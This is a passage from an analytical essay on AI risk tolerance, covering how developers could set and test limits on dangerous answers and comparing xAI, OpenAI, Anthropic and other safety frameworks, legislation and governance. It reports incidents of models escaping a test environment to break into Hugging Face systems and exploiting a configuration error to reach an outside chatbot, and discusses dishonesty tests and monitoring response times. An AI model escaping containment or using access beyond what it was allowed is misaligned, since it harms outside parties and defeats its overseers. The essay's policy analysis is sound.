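The guesses about attackers are harder to correct. Suppose the developer thinks there might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 groups a year, each with a chance of success between 0.1% and 10%. At the optimistic end, the developer can let 1 request in 100 through, so the filter is enough and the model needs no limit. At the pessimistic end, the developer can let only 1 in a million through, and the model can comply with only 1 request in 10,000. The attacker estimates alone can move the training limit from 100% to 0.01%.

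When the success rate is uncertain, the developer should use its average rather than its most likely value, because the tolerance concerns the expected number of catastrophes. If there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the average is 5.9%, so the safeguards must be about six times stricter than the most likely value suggests. The number of attackers may also depend on the model, since a model known to be useful could attract more of them.

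### How many tests a limit needs

Once the developer has a limit, it has to show that the model meets it. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. With a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate:

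| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | About 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 470 for a 1% limit and 47,000 for a 0.01% limit. The test is also hard to pass for a model that only just meets the limit. If the model's true failure rate is 0.9%, it has only a 7% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.035%. A developer that wants to pass reliably must either train to a stricter standard or run more trials and allow a few failures.

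Testing the safeguards separately would take 600 trials instead of 30,000, but only by assuming that their failures are independent. The developer would test the model on 300 dangerous requests and the filter on 300 harmful answers, then multiply the two 1% rates to get 0.01%. To find shared failures at the required rate, the developer has to send dangerous requests through the whole system.

The trials must also be independent of one another and resemble what attackers would do. Testing 300 rewordings of one question provides much less evidence than testing 300 different attacks. If testers use only methods they already know, even a million trials without a violation provide little evidence about methods invented later.

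People can't easily grade 30,000 answers, so the developer would probably use another model as a judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, people have about 30 false alarms to check, which is manageable. But if the judge misses half of the harmful answers, a run with no detected failures is evidence only that the failure rate is below 0.02%, twice the intended limit.

These counts cover only the safeguards. No number of trials on a model can establish how many groups want to cause a catastrophe or how likely they are to succeed with its help.

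### Whether the estimates are good enough to act on

Campos and colleagues argue that a developer without an explicit tolerance still has an implicit one, set by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't tell what it is. They warn that risk could then keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards fall behind. They want firm rules derived from risk models, under which a developer that can't meet the required level of protection would have to stop. Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk estimate determine that decision.

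The firmer position depends on a quantitative link between a model's capabilities and real risk, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is hard to establish with current methods. A rule that halts development at a score of 60% needs good evidence that 60% corresponds to the tolerance. Without it, the rule could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

More recent work doesn't suggest that the difficulty has gone away. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. They say methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools people connect to them. They also say most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.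 This is a serious problem for any calculation like the one above, because the total omits any scenario that nobody has listed.

Even in the nuclear industry, which has far more operating data than AI, regulators don't treat risk estimates as exact. ONR tells inspectors to use its targets as approximate guidelines and to take a pessimistic view when a plant only just meets one. It warns them not to get drawn into arguments over small revisions that would bring an estimate within a target, since these don't make an unsafe plant safe. Its 2026 draft adds that when knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus on the hazard itself. The closest equivalent for AI is to rely mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for now.

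But rough estimates can rule out a bad limit. With the ranges used above for attackers, the allowable share of requests that get through is between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. A system that lets through 1 in 20 fails even on the most optimistic assumptions. A system that lets through 1 in 10,000 passes on the middle assumptions but fails on the pessimistic ones, so calling it "within tolerance" would hide that the result depends on the assumptions.

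A reviewer can also work backwards from a proposed limit. If a developer proposes a training limit of 5%, with the same filter and tolerance, one dangerous request in 2,000 would get through. That is acceptable only if attackers with the model's full help would cause no more than 0.2 catastrophes a year, for example if 20 groups each had a 1% chance of causing one that year. The developer may have good reasons to believe this, but it now has to give them, and people who know more about attackers can dispute the figure. Such rough estimates are good enough for rejecting limits and exposing assumptions, but too weak to justify releasing a model because its calculated risk falls just below the tolerance.

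## What developers' safety frameworks specify

A safety framework needs five things to show how much risk a developer accepts: the harm it wants to prevent, the highest acceptable probability of that harm, the model ability that triggers extra safeguards, the safeguards themselves, and a test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers usually describe the harm and the triggering ability but rarely give the probability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared the 2025 policies of eight AI companies and found numeric risk thresholds only at xAI, which makes the Grok models and has since removed those numbers. It found no published framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

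### xAI's two rates

The *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, August 2025) set two numeric conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on the MASK test had to be below 1 in 2. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, end of December 2025) repeated both conditions. xAI was still assessing models under that framework the following April, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

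The first rate comes from an internal set of harmless and restricted questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The restricted questions presumably cover the five steps toward a weapon that xAI's models should not help with: planning, getting around controls on supplies, acquiring dangerous materials, learning what makes a pathogen more harmful, and using certain laboratory methods. If answering a restricted question has a cost of 1, the condition works like a cost limit of 0.05. But xAI applied it as a test before release and did not describe it as a constraint on training.

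Whether xAI's rate of 1 in 20 is strict enough depends on how many attackers send requests and how likely each is to cause a catastrophe with the model's help. The most optimistic of the invented figures used earlier assumed 10 groups a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the model helps them. Letting 1 in 20 requests through would then cause an expected 10 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0005 catastrophes a year, five times the tolerance in that example. The rate would stay within that tolerance only if there were at most two such groups a year. xAI never adopted that tolerance, so the calculation doesn't prove that its rate was too loose, but it shows the kind of argument xAI would have needed to make.

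Repeated tries would raise the risk further. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 tries would give a better than even chance of getting at least one. A model could also pass while answering a larger share of the questions in one area. For example, if a quarter of the test questions were about laboratory methods, a model that answered 15% of those and none of the rest would pass.

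xAI did not give the size of the test alongside the rate, so readers couldn't tell how precise a passing result would be.

MASK measures honesty. Testers ask a model a neutral question, then pressure it to lie and compare the two responses. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is counted as mistaken rather than dishonest. xAI included the test because it thought a tendency to deceive might make people more likely to lose control of an AI system. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, and it is hard to think of a tolerance for loss of control that would lead to such a high limit.

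xAI explained why it used these tests but gave no reason for either value. It also acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, in which case the measured rate could be lower than the real one.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. The version in the AI Lab Watch newsletter adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. The criticism of the MASK limit seems right. Honesty under pressure may be relevant to control, but a limit of one half excludes only models that lie most of the time.

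The post also says that xAI decided the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, were not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI's framework made no exception for coding models. Outsiders could point out this inconsistency only because xAI had published a limit without exemptions.

### xAI's current text

xAI (2026) left out both rates in the version that took effect on June 30. It now promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk, with a margin of safety, and to base the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. It doesn't publish the criteria. It plans to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but does not identify any probability as too high.

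The new text covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The old rates covered only biology, chemistry and honesty, so xAI had no numeric limit for hacking. In December, it judged its models less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking. In June, it wrote that frontier models in general could already give attackers meaningful help, but it still set no such limit. xAI commits to a full assessment at least once a year and says it will not proceed with developing or releasing a model unless it judges the risks acceptable.

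In December, xAI applied its strongest safeguards against weapons to requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction. It now applies them to requests that show an intent to develop, use or spread such weapons. A request disguised as coursework could pose a risk without showing any intent, so the new wording may cover less, depending on how xAI's filters apply it.

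xAI also writes that it reviews "the risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but it doesn't describe any tiers. The sentence is identical to one that OpenAI had published a month earlier, as is the sentence before it. OpenAI's document does have tiers, so xAI may have borrowed the wording without the system it refers to.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, is its own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) wrote "remains the foundation" of its approach when it announced the newer document.

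OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently minimized", although the whole test for residual risk depends on it.

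OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more exact about the harm. It covers severe harm, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that match California law. OpenAI then sorts model abilities into three tiers for each of three risks:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Gives small organizations substantial help, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
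| Biological and chemical weapons | Adds little to what search engines provide, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect evasion |

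OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can control better by monitoring models after release. It describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

The cyberattack tiers are supposed to be measurable, but terms such as "many", "substantial" and "reasonably hardened" leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that would indicate a model may have reached a new tier, but doesn't list them in the framework. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability. If a model scores high, OpenAI investigates further, for example by having human experts try to misuse it. The final decision reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

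For the second tier of biological and chemical weapons risk, OpenAI uses an unusually clear baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It compares the help a novice gets from the model with that baseline. This measures marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to some alternative. Because the year is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise as other companies release better models. The baseline for the first cyberattack tier is "publicly available resources", which improve every year.

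### Safety margins without a number

OpenAI adds safety margins when it judges a model's abilities. It treats the best performance its testers obtain as a minimum, since users may later find better tools or techniques. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The margin therefore brought the safeguards forward by more than three weeks, but it also disrupted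 the company's research.

A margin on residual risk is harder to interpret. A company that tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster and wants a tenfold margin should release a model only if it estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000 or lower. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" around "acceptable levels" of risk but publishes neither the level nor the size of the margin. Readers therefore can't tell whether it has a strict tolerance with a small margin or a loose tolerance with a large one, or check whether it stayed within either.

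OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards to bring the risk down to that level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes a justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. For models covered by EU law, it must update its report on the model if, for example, further training materially changes the model's abilities or a serious incident undermines the original reasoning.

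Here is how the *Frontier Governance Framework* compares with xAI's current text:

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe harm, with figures for deaths and damage | Severe harm in four areas, without figures |
| Acceptable probability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Triggering ability | Three tiers for each of three risks | Tiers mentioned but not described |
| Required safeguard | Suited to the model's abilities and how OpenAI releases it | Refusal training, written instructions to the model and filters, "as appropriate" |
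| Test for residual risk | Within acceptable levels, with a safety margin | Within acceptable levels, with a safety margin |

OpenAI may have an unpublished numerical risk tolerance, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it presumably has internal figures to compare with such a tolerance.

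### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was more cautious. It promised to "evolve" the framework and described new safeguards already in place.

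Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the old framework to classify Astra as Critical. On September 28, OpenAI called safety cases for training an "aspirational north star" and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices involved. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes current practice, and there is no sign that it replaced the *Preparedness Framework*. The two frameworks therefore appear to remain in force, and the rewrite appears to be unfinished.

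The November post adds a decision point. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model. The report mentions no number for that standard.

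OpenAI publishes response times for safety problems. Its central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These checks apply to training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

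Outsiders can use such numbers to compare a developer's promises with what it did. On September 20, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI took much longer than its August rule allowed. The 35-second figure wouldn't include such a delay because it is measured from when someone gives the order.

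In Campos and colleagues' terms, these response times are key control indicators. To set a violation budget, OpenAI would also have to explain what harm a model could do in those 30 minutes and how likely that harm would have to be to make the delay unacceptable.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute compared what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had committed to by autumn 2025. All three relied on written descriptions of dangerous abilities.

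Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in effect at the time, had thresholds for weapons and for AI systems that do AI research. A model that crossed one needed a stronger set of safeguards, which had to make it robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse and highly protected against most attackers trying to steal it. Anthropic gave no maximum success rate for either kind of attack, and it had not yet defined the next set of safeguards. For weapons, it said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept a more specific list of worrying abilities, which it shared only with selected organizations.

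Google DeepMind called its thresholds critical capability levels. It matched its misuse thresholds to recommended levels of security against theft, based on a scale from the research organization RAND. For AI research, a model reached the first of two levels when it substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the second when it could fully automate the work of an AI research team. For models that might work against their developers, Google DeepMind required automated monitoring at a first level of ability and was still looking for a way to handle a second.

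Meta's rules were the easiest to follow. Meta would release a model that gave no significant help with a catastrophic attack, withhold one that gave significant help, and stop development if the model could "uniquely enable" such an attack. The word "uniquely" made the rule depend on what else was available, so Meta might not have had to stop developing a model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The rules also included no measures of how well Meta's safeguards worked.

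The Future of Life Institute lists all these thresholds under risk tolerance and describes Anthropic's as the most risk the company would manage with its existing safeguards. That reading is generous, because a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain once better safeguards are in place.

All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so the comparison applies only to 2025. Google DeepMind issued a new version in April 2026, Meta has published a second framework, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Anthropic's policy now provides for reports in which the company assesses the risks of its models. These reports can estimate residual risk, but readers need to know the company's risk tolerance to judge whether the estimate is low enough.

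### Whether the science is too immature for numbers

A December 2025 assessment of providers' frameworks scored all of them below 25% on defining risk tolerance. xAI's two rates were in force that month, so publishing numbers was apparently not enough to earn a good score. Based on the Future of Life Institute's comparison, this was probably because xAI hadn't tied its rates to any particular threat or explained which safeguards a model would need if it exceeded them.

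Broader ratings can hide this gap, because a company can test its models thoroughly and explain its methods well without disclosing how much risk it accepts. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively well-established safety framework. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade.

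Developers reply that the science is too immature for firm numbers, and this argument has some merit. xAI writes that the likelihood of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. The attacker estimates in the previous section had the same kind of uncertainty.

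The assessors answer, much as Campos and colleagues do, that companies act on some tolerance anyway. OpenAI's procedure supports this. The company compares a model's residual risk with an acceptable level and holds the model back if the risk is higher, which requires some idea of that level. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but it doesn't explain publishing nothing.

The immaturity argument is also weaker for limits on measured behavior than for limits on the probability of a catastrophe. xAI could count how many restricted questions its model answered, so it could have kept, justified or tightened its limit on those answers without solving the harder problem of forecasting disasters. Its current framework gives no reason for dropping the limit.

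## Who has the authority to set the number

xAI published two numeric limits in August 2025 and dropped them ten months later, and it needed nobody else's permission to do either. Other developers divide the authority more. One person may propose a limit, another approve it, a third check that the company keeps to it, and a fourth overrule the decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model, and boards can step in. Laws in California and the European Union make developers publish their rules, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

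Cost limits in training get less formal oversight than risk tolerances do. They don't appear in either of OpenAI's two frameworks. If the company uses any, its research staff presumably choose them, and annotators influence what the limits measure.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Before a release, OpenAI's staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group receives a second report describing the safeguards and estimating the residual risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

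The advisory group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster", since leadership can decide without it. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. An adviser who objects to a release therefore depends for reappointment on the people who want to release the model.

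The group does have some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, or descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm, that OpenAI uses to set its capability thresholds. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides.

OpenAI gives each safeguard an "efficacy threshold", a level of performance it should reach. For a filter, the threshold might be the largest share of attacks allowed through, which would make it a violation budget. OpenAI publishes no values for these thresholds and doesn't say who sets them.

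The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits above the CEO. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, has since added Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models for the US government. A release doesn't need the board's approval in advance, so the board has to intervene to use these powers.

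Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* follow the same process. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and the CEO or a designee decides, so the executive bound by a threshold can also loosen it unless the board objects.

OpenAI's heads of safety systems, preparedness and information security are among the senior staff who can propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a term that does not require either body to approve them.

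OpenAI's release of Astra shows how much leadership can decide. In the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Astra then reached the threshold, and OpenAI released it. The *Safety overview* for Astra describes stronger protections, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with, so OpenAI decided both what would be sufficient and whether it had done it.

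OpenAI's rules allow its leadership to override internal safety advice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29, 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the weak point was the decision to override the advice.

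The advisers also depend on staff who can assess models well. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even a strong team can misjudge a model, and the people who estimate a model's abilities help decide how closely it is monitored. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

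In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can find problems that the company missed or played down, but under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

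### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic gives its board a more direct say over the rules. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force until February 2026, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

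The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This is meant to give people who don't profit from a release power over those who do. But that power has limits, according to Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026. The seven co-founders hold a single share through a company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing the directors the trust chooses. The terms of the trust's power can also be amended.

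In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 with a comprehensive rewrite that introduced reports quantifying the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, gave the trust regular briefings, the power to request an outside review of a risk report, and the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The last power matters because a company could otherwise choose sympathetic reviewers.

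None of these powers lets the trust set or veto a level of risk. If Anthropic estimated the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 5,000 and a reviewer concluded it was 1 in 1,000, the trust couldn't use these powers to block a release on that basis.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, but it was voluntary.

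An earlier episode shows why it matters who does the checking. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also left some basic techniques out of its tests, an omission that could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic assessed its own lapses and then changed the rule with no outsider involved.

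Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of many of its revisions, so readers can see what has changed. In May 2026, for example, version 3.3 revised the threshold for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. Readers have no formal way to challenge that reason.

### What California and the EU leave open

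California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risks and how it governs these decisions internally. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must follow the framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

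The act defines catastrophic risk but sets no maximum probability for it. A developer could apparently write that it accepts a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, keep to that figure and still meet these duties. It could also write a framework with no figure.

The act requires developers to follow what they publish, which gives them a reason to be vague. An attorney general could have tested xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions by counting answers. A promise to reach "an overall judgment" about the evidence is much harder to break. This difference may have played no part in xAI's change of wording.

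The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about how a developer should decide. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justify how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Developers still choose the tiers, the acceptable level of risk and the size of the margin.

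The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk. OpenAI assigns it to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which provides its models in the EU. This makes clear whom European officials should hold responsible, but it may do less to restrain the company, since the parent presumably has a lot of influence over who those directors are.

Officials have more power to overrule a developer in Europe than in California. California's SB 53 provides penalties but no procedure for blocking a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer after the fact, but no published number specifies the level of risk at which it would.

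### How severe a harm has to be

Lawmakers and developers have put numbers on severity more readily than on probability:

| Source | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
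| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| EU AI Act and code | No figure | No figure |

SB 53's figures apply only to a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

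The figures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* look the same as California's, but California also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would reach California's figure but not OpenAI's. The difference may matter little in practice, because OpenAI lists its figures as examples of severe harm and other harms could qualify.

The gap between OpenAI's two frameworks is much larger. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for money. OpenAI set it high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and notes that its other safeguards cover smaller harms. Still, an attack that killed 500 people would be far above the threshold in OpenAI's legal framework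 but below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI calls the foundation of the legal framework.

The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier sets a maximum annual probability for each death toll. The limit is 1 in 2.5 million for an accident with 50 deaths and 1 in 4 billion for one with 2,000. California's lawmakers chose a number of casualties but did not set a maximum probability.

### The White House accord

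The US government has so far relied on AI companies to police themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessments and supervision by independent directors. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reported. The accord mentions future laws or regulations but doesn't specify any.

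The accord had no dates at first. On December 3, the White House published the commitments below after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes these commitments. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, its subsidiary.

| Deadline | Commitment |
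|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Only the companies set risk tolerances under these commitments. Each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. If one company allows 1 in 20 dangerous requests to get through and another allows 1 in 2,000, each could pass an audit against its own standards.

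The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but no commitment requires a company to take their advice. The commitments also set no date for finishing an audit, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

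The government may later take a larger role. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Whether such a board could set a risk tolerance would depend on its powers.

Congress could move the final decision to the government. Three proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator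 could have the power to block a model but no fixed standard for deciding when to use that power.

### The case for asking the public

The people a catastrophe would harm have the most obvious claim to help choose the risk tolerance. Many of them would never have used the model. Unlike a rock climber or a driver, someone who dies in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start has not accepted the risk in return for a benefit.

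In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. The exact ratio is doubtful, since people may put up with a risk only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A regulator who based a tolerance on the risks people already live with could therefore set one they would reject if asked.

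In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power. The participants considered many of the existing risks too high. The group was small and unrepresentative, but its answers show that the level of risk people say they will accept can be lower than the level they live with.

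In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. This is evidence about the public's priorities, but a developer can't use it to choose between accepting a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of disaster. Few people have a settled view on such numbers, and their answers may depend on whether a survey describes the same risk as a percentage or as a number of deaths.

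A public panel could do better than a one-off survey, because its members would have time to hear from experts and question them. Anthropic tried public input in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles, which overlapped with the company's own by only about half. However, the participants did not choose how often a model could break them.

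The public needs to answer only part of the question. In a calculation like the earlier worked example, a panel could choose how many catastrophes a year to tolerate, which is a judgment about acceptable harm. Intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate how many groups will try to cause one and how likely they are to succeed. The developer can measure how many requests get through, and an auditor can check its work. Panel members wouldn't need to know how a filter works to choose a tolerance ten times stricter than the one in the example, which would lower the share of requests allowed through from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

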